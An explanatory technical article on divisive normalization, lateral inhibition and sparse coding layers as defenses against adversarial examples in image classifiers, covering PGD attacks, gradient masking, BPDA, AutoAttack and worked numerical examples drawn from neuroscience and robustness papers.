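# Divisive normalization, lateral inhibition and sparse coding layers as adversarial defenses

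## What are adversarial examples, and what do gain control, lateral inhibition and sparse codes compute?

Divisive normalization, lateral inhibition and sparse coding are three accounts of how neurons in the visual system restrain one another. Neuroscientists developed them between the 1950s and the 1990s to explain how single cells respond to light and pattern. Machine learning researchers later built each of them into artificial neural networks as a layer, partly to defend against attacks. An image classifier can make serious errors when someone changes the pixels by an amount that a person would hardly notice. Animal vision seems much less sensitive to such changes, so researchers asked whether layers copied from its circuits would make networks somewhat more robust.

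### Adversarial examples and how to find them

An image classifier takes in pixel values and returns a score for each possible class. It computes these scores through layers of units. A typical unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple function to the result. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that rises as the score for the correct class falls. The training program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights to determine how to adjust them. The gradient with respect to the pixels is just as easy to compute, and it gives the direction in which to change the image to make the classifier do worse.

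An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed by a small perturbation so that the model misclassifies it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines it slightly more narrowly in its taxonomy of attacks, requiring that the changed input resemble the original by some measure of distance and that the model make the prediction the attacker chose. Research on defenses usually counts any wrong prediction.

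The perturbation budget, ε, is the maximum size of the attacker's perturbation, measured by a chosen norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the size is the largest change to any one pixel, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every pixel by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Under the ℓ2 norm, the size is the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, so the attacker can make a large change to a few pixels or a tiny change to all of them.

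The standard search method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Despite the name it climbs, since the attacker wants the loss to go up. It starts at the original image, or at a random point within the budget, and repeats one step. For an ℓ∞ budget the step is

x_{t+1} = Π_ε( x_t + α · sign(∇_x L(x_t, y)) )

L is the loss, y the correct label and ∇_x L the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves up or down by the same step size α. If a pixel is then more than ε from its original value, the projection Π_ε moves it back to that limit. With ε = 8 and α = 2, a pixel that starts at 100 and whose gradient stays positive moves to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The fifth step takes it to 110, and the projection returns it to 108. For an ℓ2 budget, the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a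 fixed length, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation if its length exceeds the budget.

PGD needs access to the model to compute gradients, so it is a white-box attack, meaning one that uses full knowledge of the model. NIST acknowledges that this is a strong assumption, but justifies it as a way to test a system and its defenses against a worst-case adversary. Its definition also includes adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs against the particular defense under test. Adaptive attacks matter because a defense can stop ordinary PGD by giving it useless gradients (gradient masking) while adversarial examples still exist within the budget.

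In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals. Some attackers can submit images and use the returned labels or confidence scores to search for a perturbation by trial and error. Others use a transfer attack, in which they run PGD on a different model that they have and apply the resulting perturbation to the target. Some attacks fall between white-box and black-box, as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights.

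Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 test images right, but only 400 after PGD perturbs them. Its robust accuracy against that version of PGD is 40%. A better attack may well find adversarial examples for some of the remaining 400, so 40% is an upper bound on the model's accuracy against the best possible attack. The measured robustness of a defense therefore depends heavily on how hard the testers tried to break it.

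The most direct defense is adversarial training, in which the model trains on adversarial examples generated along the way. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) casts it as one optimization problem inside another:

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximization finds the worst perturbation δ of a training image x within the budget, and PGD approximates it. The outer minimization adjusts the weights θ to lower the average loss at those worst points. Danskin's theorem implies that the gradient computed at the perturbed image gives a valid descent direction for the whole nested expression, provided that the loss is continuously differentiable and the inner search has found a true maximizer. Practical networks often violate the smoothness condition, and PGD may not find a true maximizer, but the loss on adversarial examples fell consistently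 in the paper's training runs. This method takes more computation than ordinary training because every training step includes a PGD attack of several steps, which adds to the appeal of a defense that is built into the architecture and needs no attack during training.

### Lateral inhibition in the horseshoe crab

The horseshoe crab, *Limulus polyphemus*, has coarse compound eyes and long optic nerves, which a physiologist can fray until only one active fiber is left. H. Keffer Hartline and C. H. Graham set out to record from such fibers in 1931. Each facet of the eye has a cluster of receptor cells behind it, called an ommatidium, with its own nerve fiber that fires faster as the light on the facet gets brighter. In his Nobel lecture, *Visual receptors and retinal interaction*, Hartline (1967) recalled that he had at first thought these receptor units were independent, but then noticed that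 stray lights in the laboratory often slowed a receptor's firing.

Hartline's group found that an ommatidium's neighbors inhibit it. When they lit 20 to 30 ommatidia around a steadily lit one, its firing slowed substantially, and it recovered promptly once they turned the surrounding light off. It slowed more when the surrounding light was brighter or reached more neighbors, and close neighbors had a stronger effect, on average, than distant ones. Cutting the nerve fibers that run sideways between the ommatidia eliminated the effect.

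The simplest case has two receptors. Lit alone, receptor A gave 53 impulses in a period of 1.5 seconds and receptor B gave 46. Lit together, they gave 43 and 35. The drop in A's rate turned out to depend on what B was firing at that moment (35), and not on what B would have fired by itself (46). Inhibition in this eye is therefore recurrent: A lowers B's output, and a lower output from B means less inhibition of A. For any number of receptors Hartline and his colleague Floyd Ratliff wrote one equation each:

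r_p = e_p − Σ_j K_pj (r_j − r⁰_pj)

Here e_p is the rate at which receptor p fires when lit alone, r_p is its rate when other receptors are also active, K_pj is the strength with which receptor j inhibits it, and r⁰_pj is the firing rate below which j has no effect on it. If we ignore these thresholds, the figures above give a K of 10/35, about 0.29, for B's effect on A, and 11/43, about 0.26, for A's effect on B.

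The sum in the equation is based on an experiment by Hartline and Ratliff (1958). In *Spatial Summation of Inhibitory Influences in the Eye of Limulus*, they lit two groups of receptors near a test receptor. The groups' combined inhibition of the test receptor equaled the sum of their separate effects when they were far apart, but was usually smaller when they were close together, because each group also inhibited the other. Solving all the equations simultaneously accounts for both results.

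Artificial layers often use a simpler, one-pass version, which subtracts the neighbors' incoming signals in place of their settled outputs:

z_i = y_i − Σ_j w_ij y_j

Here y_i is the drive to unit i, the weighted sum it receives from the layer below, and w_ij sets how strongly unit j inhibits it. The layer usually sets negative results to zero. For example, if the drives in a long row of units run 10, 10, 10, 20, 20, 20 across a border between dark and light, and each unit subtracts a fifth of the drive of each immediate neighbor, the outputs are 6, 6, 4, 14, 12, 12. The subtraction reduces the response in uniform regions and creates a dip on the dark side of the border and a peak on the light side.

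People see a very similar effect in Mach bands, the dark and light stripes that appear beside a gradient of brightness. Hartline and Ratliff found the same pattern in the crab. They moved a simple gradient of light slowly across the eye while recording from one receptor. When all the other receptors were masked, its firing followed the actual light faithfully. When they were unmasked, its firing had a maximum and a minimum where a human observer sees the bands. Lateral inhibition therefore explains how an eye can exaggerate edges at the expense of evenly lit areas.

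### Divisive normalization in the visual cortex

In engineering, gain is output per unit of input, and a gain control adjusts it to suit the conditions. Neurons also have gain controls. Light levels differ by a factor of ten billion between an overcast night and a sunny day, and the retina works across this range partly by dividing each response by a term that grows with the background light. Its output is closer to contrast, the deviation from the local average, than to absolute intensity.

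The formula that machine learning adopted comes from work on a later stage, the primary visual cortex (V1). Many neurons there are simple cells, which respond to an edge or a bar at one position and orientation. Early models were linear, with a cell's response equal to a weighted sum of the light intensities within its receptive field, the patch of the scene that drives it. *Computational models of cortical visual processing* (Heeger, Simoncelli and Movshon, 1996) describes two ways in which recordings contradict these models. First, a linear cell's response would grow in proportion to contrast without limit, but real responses level off at high contrast. Second, a linear cell's response should not change when a stimulus that has no effect on its own is added. A typical simple cell responds vigorously to a grating (a pattern of parallel stripes) at its preferred orientation and not at all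 to a perpendicular one, yet its response falls to about half when the two are superimposed.

A single change to the model deals with both. Heeger (1992), in *Normalization of cell responses in cat striate cortex*, proposed that the cells inhibit one another in a way that normalizes their responses for contrast, and reported that the new model explained a significantly larger body of physiological data. In its basic form,

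z_i = y_i / (σ + Σ_j w_ij y_j)

Here y_i is again the drive to unit i, with negative values already set to zero. The units in the sum make up the normalization pool, which usually includes unit i. The constant σ prevents division by zero and sets the level at which responses start to flatten.

As an example, let σ = 10 and every weight equal 1. A grating at the preferred orientation gives a cell a drive of 10 and leaves the rest of the pool silent, so the response is 10/(10 + 10), or 0.5. Doubling the contrast doubles the drive, but the response only rises to 20/30, about 0.67. If the grating stays at its original contrast and a perpendicular grating gives other cells in the pool a total drive of 20, the response is 10/(10 + 10 + 20), or 0.25. The added grating halves the response by increasing only the divisor. Fits to real V1 cells use the same scheme, but modelers first raise the drives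 to a power, on average about 2.

Division also accounts for surround suppression, the reduction of a neuron's response by stimulation outside its classical receptive field. An experimenter shows a grating in a small disk that just covers the field, then adds a second grating in a ring around it. The ring evokes almost no response on its own, but adding it lowers the response to the disk. In the model, this happens because the normalization pool covers a wider area of the scene than the cell's own inputs do. *Brain-inspired algorithms for processing of visual data* (Strisciuglio, 2021) traces the use of surround suppression from edge and contour detectors, where it was meant to make edges stand out from texture, to convolutional networks such as AlexNet, which uses local response normalization.

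None of this depends on a particular biological circuit. Heeger and colleagues present their models as mathematical abstractions of what cortical neurons compute, so an engineer who copies the formula is copying a description of the cells' behavior. In mammalian V1, inhibition through the transmitter GABA seems to play little or no part in essential aspects of normalization, even though it is the most obvious candidate for performing the division.

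The formula needs little change to work as a network layer. Hernández-Cámara, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2024), in *Why Divisive Normalization works in image segmentation?*, put four such layers into a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. Each layer divides each response by a learned constant plus a weighted sum of the absolute responses in a 3 × 3 neighborhood, across all the feature channels, and ordinary training sets the weights. The four layers increased the number of parameters by 1.8%. The network segmented scenes better than the same network without normalization, with the largest gains at low luminance and low contrast. Fog and darkness differ from adversarial examples because nobody chooses them to exploit a particular model's weights.

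### Sparse coding of natural images

Lateral inhibition and normalization describe how a cell's response changes with the activity around it, but they don't explain why simple cells respond to small oriented edges. Sparse coding began as an attempt to explain this.

Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, started in 1996 from the conjecture that any natural image is a combination of a few elements out of a large stock. The stock is a dictionary Φ, and its elements, or atoms, are small patterns φ_i. A code for an image x is a list of coefficients a_i such that the sum of a_i φ_i comes close to x. Olshausen and Field looked for codes that minimize a cost with one term for the reconstruction error and another for the amount of activity. They tried three versions of the activity term, with similar results. The one that uses absolute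 values gives the objective now common in machine learning:

E(a) = ½ ‖x − Φa‖² + λ Σ_i |a_i|

The sum of absolute values is the ℓ1 norm of the code, and λ sets how much accuracy to give up for fewer active units. The ℓ1 term produces exact zeros because the penalty grows with the size of a coefficient at the same rate λ, even near zero. If using an atom would reduce the error more slowly than that, its coefficient stays at zero.

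The learning procedure alternates between finding the best coefficients for each image with the dictionary fixed and adjusting the dictionary slightly to reduce the remaining error. Olshausen and Field ran it on 16 × 16 pixel patches from ten photographs of natural scenes in the American northwest, and after about 400,000 presentations the 192 atoms had stabilized. Nearly all were localized, oriented, and selective for structure at a particular scale, which are the three properties that physiologists use to characterize the receptive fields of simple cells. Principal components analysis, an older method that looks for the directions of greatest variance, gives patterns that spread over the whole patch and mostly don't resemble any known cortical receptive field. The learned code was also sparser than one that used random atoms. Its kurtosis, which is high when most values lie near zero and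 a few are large, was 20, compared with 7 for the random atoms. The learned atoms matched simple-cell receptive fields well but not exactly, since they were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, while simple-cell fields are about twice as long as wide.

Computing a sparse code differs from running an ordinary layer. The coefficients are the solution of a minimization, and no single pass of weighted sums will produce them. In the equations that Olshausen and Field solved for each image, every coefficient gets a push from its atom's match to the image and a pull from the other active coefficients, in proportion to the overlap between their atoms. That pull is lateral inhibition again, now with strengths that follow from the dictionary. (The locally competitive algorithm, or LCA, is a recurrent network built on this principle.)

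For example, suppose two atoms have length 1 and an inner product of 0.8, and the image is an exact copy of atom 1. An ordinary linear layer would respond with 1 and 0.8, whereas the sparse code with λ = 0.1 is 0.9 and 0. Subtracting atom 1's contribution from the image leaves a remainder whose inner product with atom 2 is only 0.08. This is below λ, so atom 2's coefficient is 0 even though atom 2 closely resembles the image. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) extended the analysis to dictionaries with more atoms than the input has effective dimensions. The atoms then necessarily overlap, the code uses only those it needs, and the responses become nonlinear in a way that may account for weak nonlinearities in real simple cells.

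### Pointwise and population nonlinearities

In all three mechanisms, a unit's output also depends on what other units in the layer receive. *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks* (Paiton, Frye and colleagues, 2020) calls this a population nonlinearity. The usual building blocks of a deep network instead use pointwise nonlinearities, which are functions of a single unit's weighted sum. The most common is rectification, which sets negative sums to zero, and the sigmoid is another.

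When the input changes in a direction orthogonal to a unit's weights, the unit's weighted sum stays the same, and so does its output under a pointwise nonlinearity, however large the change. Under a population nonlinearity, the output generally changes, because the new input usually alters the weighted sums of other units, which feed into the divisor, the subtraction or the competition. For example, the perpendicular grating adds nothing to the cell's drive but halves its response.

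A population nonlinearity also changes the gradient available to an attacker. In a rectified layer, the derivative of a unit's output is either 0 or 1 with respect to its own summed input, and 0 with respect to any other unit's. With a population nonlinearity, the derivatives form a full matrix (the Jacobian) whose entries vary with the layer's activity.

### Why anyone expected these layers to resist attack

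Paiton and colleagues suggest that deep networks are fragile partly because people build them as a one-way cascade of filters and pointwise functions. Researchers working on defenses often have two more specific hopes.

One is that stronger signals will suppress small disturbances. The budget keeps a perturbation small, so the responses it evokes in an early layer should be weaker than those evoked by the image's real edges and textures. If strong responses suppress weak ones, much of the perturbation should fade before it reaches later layers. In the normalization example with σ = 10, a disturbance that gives an otherwise silent unit a drive of 1 produces a response of 1/11, about 0.09, when nothing else is active. When a feature with a drive of 40 is also active, the response to the same disturbance falls to 1/51, about 0.02.

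Keeping only a few units active may also limit the damage a perturbation can do. A perturbation can shift many responses slightly, each in the harmful direction, and the next layer adds up the shifts. If 1,000 units each shift by 0.01 and the next layer weights each of them by 1 or −1, the total can reach 10. In a sparse code, or in a winner-take-all layer that keeps only its largest responses, most units are exactly zero and stay there unless the input changes enough to activate them. If 50 units are active and the rest stay at zero, the same shifts add up to at most 0.5.

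## How can one tell a less sensitive network from one whose gradients mislead the attacker?

A layer that weakens small perturbations should raise accuracy under PGD. Gradient masking also raises it, so one cannot distinguish the two from a table of PGD accuracies.

It helps to think in distances. Let the margin m(x) be the output for the correct class minus the largest output for any other class, so that the network makes an error when the margin falls below zero. Near an image the margin is often roughly linear, and the ℓ2 distance to the closest misclassified input is then about

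d ≈ m(x) / ‖∇m(x)‖

With a margin of 2 and a gradient of length 4, the distance to the decision boundary is 2/4 = 0.5. If a new layer halves the gradient and leaves the margin unchanged, the distance doubles to 1, and any attacker needs a larger perturbation. If the layer halves both, the distance is still 0.5, because the layer has rescaled the gradients without changing the decisions. The formula can also fail when the gradient at the image is zero, noisy or discontinuous, because the gradient then gives no information about where the margin reaches zero. In this case, called gradient masking, PGD may move erratically or not at all even though the closest misclassified input is as near as before.

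Smaller gradients alone do not even slow PGD down, because it takes only the signs or the direction of the gradient and sets the step length itself. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, build this normalization into their general formula for the attack. For any positive constant c,

sign(c·g) = sign(g) and c·g / ‖c·g‖ = g / ‖g‖

A gradient of (0.3, −0.4) and the same gradient divided by 1,000 both give the normalized step (0.6, −0.8). A layer that shrinks every entry of the gradient by the same factor therefore does not change the attack, as long as the computer can still represent the numbers.

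### Multiplying the outputs by 100

That proviso matters in practice. Take a classifier with two classes whose outputs for some image are 5 for the correct class and 3 for the wrong one, a margin of 2. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, turns the outputs z into probabilities p_i = e^{z_i} / Σ_j e^{z_j} and equals −log p_y for the correct class y. With only one wrong class w, its gradient with respect to the pixels is

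∇L = p_w (∇z_w − ∇z_y)

Here p_w is 1/(1 + e²), about 0.12, and PGD works normally.

Multiplying both outputs by 100 doesn't change which is larger for any image, so every prediction and every adversarial example stays the same. But the margin is now 200, so p_w is about e^−200, or 10^−87. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 10^−45, so the computer stores p_w as zero. Every entry of the gradient is then zero, and so is its sign. PGD therefore returns the image it started from, and the evaluation counts that image as a success for the defense.

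The attacker can restore the attack by maximizing the raw output difference z_w − z_y. Its gradient is 100 times the gradient of the original difference, but taking the sign removes the factor of 100.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this problem in a model by Atzmon and colleagues for CIFAR-10 (small color photographs in ten classes). The model classified 81.3% of unperturbed images correctly. At ε = 0.031, PGD on the cross-entropy loss reduced accuracy only to 78.94%, whatever the step size, because nearly all gradient entries were zero. PGD on the raw output difference reduced it to about 40%. Dividing the outputs by a constant before computing the cross-entropy also made the attack work. Atzmon and colleagues had reported 43.17%, so they had evidently used a suitable attack, but someone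 who ran only the standard one would have concluded that the model was nearly twice as robust as it was.

Even the raw difference depends on scale, and an extreme enough scaling could in principle mask it too. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference of logits ratio, or DLR loss (logits are the raw outputs):

DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

The denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest outputs. Outputs of 5, 3 and 1 give −0.5, and so do 500, 300 and 100.

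### Saturated networks and steeper rectifiers

A similar problem appeared early in biologically inspired networks. Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, drew on the dendrites of neurons, whose branches can act like switches. The voltage in such a branch is either far below threshold or far above it, so a small disturbance seldom flips the switch. To reproduce this in an artificial network, they added a training penalty that pushes each unit's input toward the flat parts of its activation function, where the unit is saturated.

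Nayebi and Ganguli tested the networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, mainly with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step of size ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. At ε = 0.25, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a saturated convolutional network kept 98.45% accuracy, compared with 5.62% for an ordinary network and 83.83% for one trained on FGSM examples. Iterative attacks also did poorly. In some cases, such as changing a 3 into a 7, 30 million steps of a gradient-based optimizer failed. Nayebi and Ganguli also moved in a straight line from an image of one digit to an image of another, and found that the saturated network's output stayed flat for long stretches and then switched abruptly. They thought this flatness probably made the networks robust. But if the output switched at the same distance as in an ordinary network, all the same adversarial examples would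 still exist, and a gradient attack would just have no slope to follow towards them.

Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, trained their own saturated networks and examined the gradients. In a network of sigmoid units, which squash any input into the range from 0 to 1, more than 98% of the gradient entries were exactly zero. The rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network. For 97.9% of the images every entry was zero, so FGSM left them unchanged. It succeeded on 62% of the remaining images.

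Brendel and Bethge lowered the gain of the sigmoids while computing the gradient. At an input of 40, a sigmoid's output rounds to 1 and its slope to 0. With a quarter of the gain, the effective input is 10, the output is 0.99995 and the slope is 0.000045. That slope is small, but the attack uses only the gradient's sign, so any nonzero value is enough. When they applied the resulting perturbations to the original saturated network, its accuracy fell from 96.6% to 1.7%, compared with 2.5% for their ordinary network under attack. The accuracy of a saturated network of rectified units fell from 98.0% to 8.4% when they scaled down its last layer in a similar way. They had no access to Nayebi and Ganguli's code and did not claim certainty about the original networks, but their versions reproduced the published robustness and lost nearly all of it when attacked with a better gradient.

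Borji (2020), in *Harnessing adversarial examples with a surprisingly simple defense*, trained networks with ordinary rectified units and then raised the slope of the rectifiers at test time, by a factor of up to 100. On MNIST, FGSM had no effect on accuracy at slopes of 10 and 100, and PGD also did badly. Yet the change is close to the output-scaling example. Without the bias terms, a slope of 100 in three successive layers would multiply the outputs by a million and leave the predictions unchanged. The defense had no effect on DeepFool, which estimates the distance to the nearest decision boundary by dividing an output difference by its gradient, so the scale cancels.

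Borji suspected exploding gradients, but found it strange that the defense protected less against targeted attacks, which push the image toward a class the attacker chooses. Saturated probabilities would explain this difference better. When the network is almost certain of the correct class, the loss for that class is flat, but the loss for any other class is large and has a steep gradient. Borji also trained a second network to reproduce the defended network's outputs and ran the attacks on this copy. The resulting perturbations severely reduced the defended network's accuracy.

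### Tests for masked gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018 and concluded that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six completely and one partly. Some defenses contained non-differentiable or numerically unstable steps, others made random choices at test time, and a few ran the input through a long iterative computation in which gradients vanish or explode. Layers modeled on the visual system can have such features by design. The output of a winner-take-all layer jumps whenever the ranking of its units changes, and a recurrent sparse coding network is a very deep computation when unrolled in time.

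Several quick tests rest on the fact that an attacker with more power should never do worse. Iterative attacks should beat single-step ones, white-box attacks should beat black-box ones, and a larger budget should never lower the success rate. If random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where PGD finds none, PGD is failing. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) add in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that accuracy must drop to chance once the budget is large enough. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn any image into a uniform gray square, so no classifier can tell what it showed. With no limit on the budget, accuracy should reach zero. If a network still scores well at such budgets, the attack is failing to find adversarial examples that exist.

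When a defense fails one of these tests, the evaluator has to repair the attack. BPDA, the backward pass differentiable approximation, deals with a step that has no useful derivative. Suppose a defense first cleans the image with a function g and then classifies it with f. If g changes the image only slightly, the attacker runs the real g on the way forward and treats it as the identity on the way back:

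∇_x f(g(x)) ≈ ∇_z f(z), evaluated at z = g(x)

If g isn't close to the identity, the attacker can replace it on the backward pass with any smooth function that resembles it. The gradient is then slightly wrong at each step, so the attack may need more steps. Replacing g on the forward pass as well usually works much worse, because the attack then targets a different network.

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its developers designed an attack for these discrete codes and reported 80% accuracy against it on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 when they combined the encoding with adversarial training. They also found that perturbations transferred from another model reduced accuracy to 67%, further than their white-box attack did, which was a warning sign. Athalye and colleagues then applied BPDA, replacing each jump in the code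 with a ramp on the backward pass, and accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding gave 47%. The encoding had made the final network worse by weakening the attack used in training.

Where the loss is jagged, the gradient at a point is accurate but holds only for a tiny neighborhood. An attacker can average it over many nearby points,

ḡ(x) = (1/M) Σ_j ∇L(x + δ_j)

with small random shifts δ_j, which recovers the slope over a wider region. Tramèr and colleagues used 20,000 shifts per step to reduce a winner-take-all network to 0% accuracy. For defenses that make random choices, the attacker averages over the choices instead.

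Gradient-free attacks can search by trial and error or estimate the slope from differences between the outputs at nearby inputs. They need many more queries, and Carlini and colleagues note that more than 100,000 per image is not unusual. Transfer attacks need fewer queries but are weaker. According to Tramèr and colleagues, even the best usually succeed less than half the time, so they can't refute a claimed robust accuracy of 50% or lower.

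PGD can also get stuck for ordinary reasons, such as a bad starting point or too few steps. Carlini and colleagues recommend using at least ten random starting points and checking that doubling the number of steps does not raise the attack's success rate. In Tramèr and colleagues' experience, repeated runs can often lower the measured accuracy by 10% or more.

Minimum-norm attacks look for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. One version maximizes L(x′) − λ‖x′ − x‖ and searches for the value of λ that gives the smallest successful perturbation. The attack yields a distance for each image, which should be larger for a less sensitive network. This distance is only an upper bound on the true minimum, because the attack may miss a closer adversarial example, particularly if the gradients it uses are masked.

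Passing all of these tests doesn't prove that a defense is sound. Carlini and colleagues call their checklist neither necessary nor sufficient, and ask evaluators to think about why that defense might stop an attack. Adversarial training is a useful comparison, because Athalye and colleagues could not reduce its claimed accuracy and saw no signs of gradient masking.

### AutoAttack and the front end that defeated its gradient attacks

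Croce and Hein combined several of these ideas in AutoAttack, which needs no tuning. It has four parts:

- PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with a step size that starts at 2ε and halves whenever progress stalls
- the same procedure on a targeted DLR loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn
- FAB, a minimum-norm attack
- Square, a gradient-free attack that makes random changes, with 5,000 queries per image

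AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. For 48 of them, they found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported, and in 13 cases the difference was more than 10 percentage points.

The accuracy under each separate attack is also informative. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* kept 44.75%, 44.28% and 44.75% accuracy under the three gradient attacks, and 53.10% under Square, which uses no gradients. When gradients are usable, one expects gradient attacks to agree with one another and beat the gradient-free attack, as they do here. Another defense kept 89.48% accuracy under PGD on the cross-entropy loss but 0% under PGD on the DLR loss.

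Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack as a minimal test. In the same year, Tramèr and colleagues argued that no fixed procedure could replace an adaptive attack. They had broken thirteen published defenses, almost all of which had already been evaluated adaptively in some way, and no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen.

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, later found a striking example. They placed a small denoising network in front of a trained classifier and froze the classifier. The front end was fully differentiable and had a skip connection, which adds the input image directly to the network's output and normally helps gradients to flow. They trained it on adversarial examples for one epoch (one pass through the data) or less, at a tiny learning rate, so it barely altered the images. These are the results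 for ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on 500 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255:

| Attack | Accuracy without front end | Accuracy with front end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 91% |
| PGD, 50 steps, five starts | 0% | 88% |
| AutoAttack's gradient attacks | – | 75% |
| Square | 1% | 1% |
| PGD with gradients estimated from output differences | 3% | 5% |
| PGD with BPDA | – | 0% |

Adding a front end that barely changes the image raised a classifier's accuracy under PGD from 0% to 88%. BPDA broke this defense by treating the front end as the identity and using the gradient of the classifier alone. Boytsov and colleagues checked for numerical anomalies and concluded that the gradients were masked, although the network had none of the usual causes of masking. Two other results supported this conclusion. When they added such front ends to adversarially trained classifiers, accuracy did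 not reach zero even at ε = 1, a budget large enough to replace any image with any other. On adversarially trained networks without a front end, estimated gradients worked less well than true ones, as expected when gradients aren't masked.

A differentiable layer can still give an attacker useless gradients, so tests of a normalization or sparse coding front end should also include an attack that bypasses it.

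AutoAttack succeeded against the single network only because it includes Square. Boytsov and colleagues also built a randomized ensemble, which picks one of three defended networks at random for each query. The random choice makes it hard to measure whether a change made by Square has helped the attack. With classifiers that had undergone mild adversarial training, the ensemble kept 90.8% accuracy under an extended version of AutoAttack for randomized models. The best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks defenses by AutoAttack and doesn't accept randomized ones, had 71.1%. Perturbations computed on the classifiers without their front ends reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 18.2%.

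## Does divisive normalization move the decision boundary or only rescale responses?

A divisive normalization layer is smooth and deterministic, so automatic differentiation gives its exact gradient. Smaller gradients alone do not protect a network. To protect it, the layer has to change how some inputs are classified by moving the decision boundary away from real images.

### The Jacobian

Write the layer as z_i = y_i / D_i, with the divisor D_i = σ + Σ_j w_ij y_j. The quotient rule gives

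∂z_i/∂y_j = δ_ij / D_i − y_i w_ij / D_i²

where δ_ij is 1 if i and j are the same unit and 0 otherwise. Suppose the drive to unit j rises by a small amount h. If j is unit i itself, the numerator rises by h, which adds h/D_i to the output. This is the first term. The rise also increases the divisor by w_ij h, whichever unit j is, and so lowers the output by y_i w_ij h / D_i². This is the second term.

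For a silent unit, y_i is zero and only the first term remains, so the unit's sensitivity is 1/D_i, which is small when the rest of the pool is active. The hope that strong features will suppress small disturbances rests on this case. For an active unit, the second term also lets an attacker lower the unit's response by raising its neighbors' drives without changing its own.

### Two units with equal and unequal divisors

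Take two units with drives y = (3, 1), and let the network choose the class of the larger one. With σ = 1 and every weight equal to 1, both units have the divisor 1 + 3 + 1 = 5, and the outputs are z = (0.6, 0.2). The Jacobian is

| | Change in y₁ | Change in y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on z₁ | 1/5 − 3/25 = 0.08 | −3/25 = −0.12 |
| Effect on z₂ | −1/25 = −0.04 | 1/5 − 1/25 = 0.16 |

All the sensitivities are small with the layer, whereas without it the diagonal entries would be 1 and the others 0. An attacker who wants to weaken unit 1's output does better by raising the input to unit 2 than by lowering the input to unit 1.

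But the boundary has not moved. The margin is now

z₁ − z₂ = (y₁ − y₂) / (1 + y₁ + y₂)

which is zero exactly where y₁ = y₂, as before. An attacker who can raise only y₂ must still take it from 1 to 3. The Euclidean distance to the boundary is still √2, about 1.41. The estimate from the previous section, margin divided by gradient length, gives 0.4/0.305, or about 1.31. It is slightly off because the normalized margin is curved. The gradient has shrunk to about a fifth of its former length, and the network is exactly as easy to fool.

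Now give the units different divisors, D₁ = 1 + 2y₂ and D₂ = 1 + y₁, so that unit 2 inhibits unit 1 twice as strongly as unit 1 inhibits unit 2. The outputs tie when

y₁(1 + y₁) = y₂(1 + 2y₂)

At y₁ = 3 the left side is 12, and the solution is y₂ ≈ 2.21. The layer has brought the boundary closer, since the attacker now has to raise y₂ by only 1.21 instead of 2. Inputs on the other side become harder to attack. If y₂ is 3, unit 1 must now reach about 4.11 to overtake unit 2, instead of 3. Unequal divisors therefore move the decision boundary, but they enlarge one class's region by shrinking the other's. Whether that helps on average depends on where the images lie.

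### Faint images

If σ is zero, multiplying all the drives by a positive number c multiplies every divisor by c too, and the outputs stay the same. Such a layer is scale-invariant, and differentiating z(cy) = z(y) shows how its sensitivity depends on contrast:

J(cy) = J(y) / c

With the divisor y₁ + y₂, the drives (3, 1) and (0.3, 0.1) both give the outputs (0.75, 0.25), but the Jacobian is ten times as large at the lower contrast. Adding 0.1 to the second drive raises the second output to 0.27 at high contrast and to 0.40 at low contrast.

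*Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) uses similar reasoning about a simpler operation, dividing each color channel by a fixed standard deviation before the image enters a network. It proves that if the network amplifies a perturbation by at most a factor L, the whole pipeline amplifies it by at most L/σ_min, where σ_min is the smallest standard deviation. A smaller σ_min therefore loosens the bound. But the bound only limits the size of the response, and the margin can grow along with the response.

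The same caution applies to the scale-invariant layer. The faint input (0.3, 0.1) is 0.2 away from a tie in y₂ and the bright one is 2 away, but these distances would be the same without the layer. As the image fades, the margin of a linear network shrinks while its gradient stays constant. In a scale-invariant network, the margin stays constant while the gradient grows, so the distance to the tie falls in proportion to contrast in both cases.

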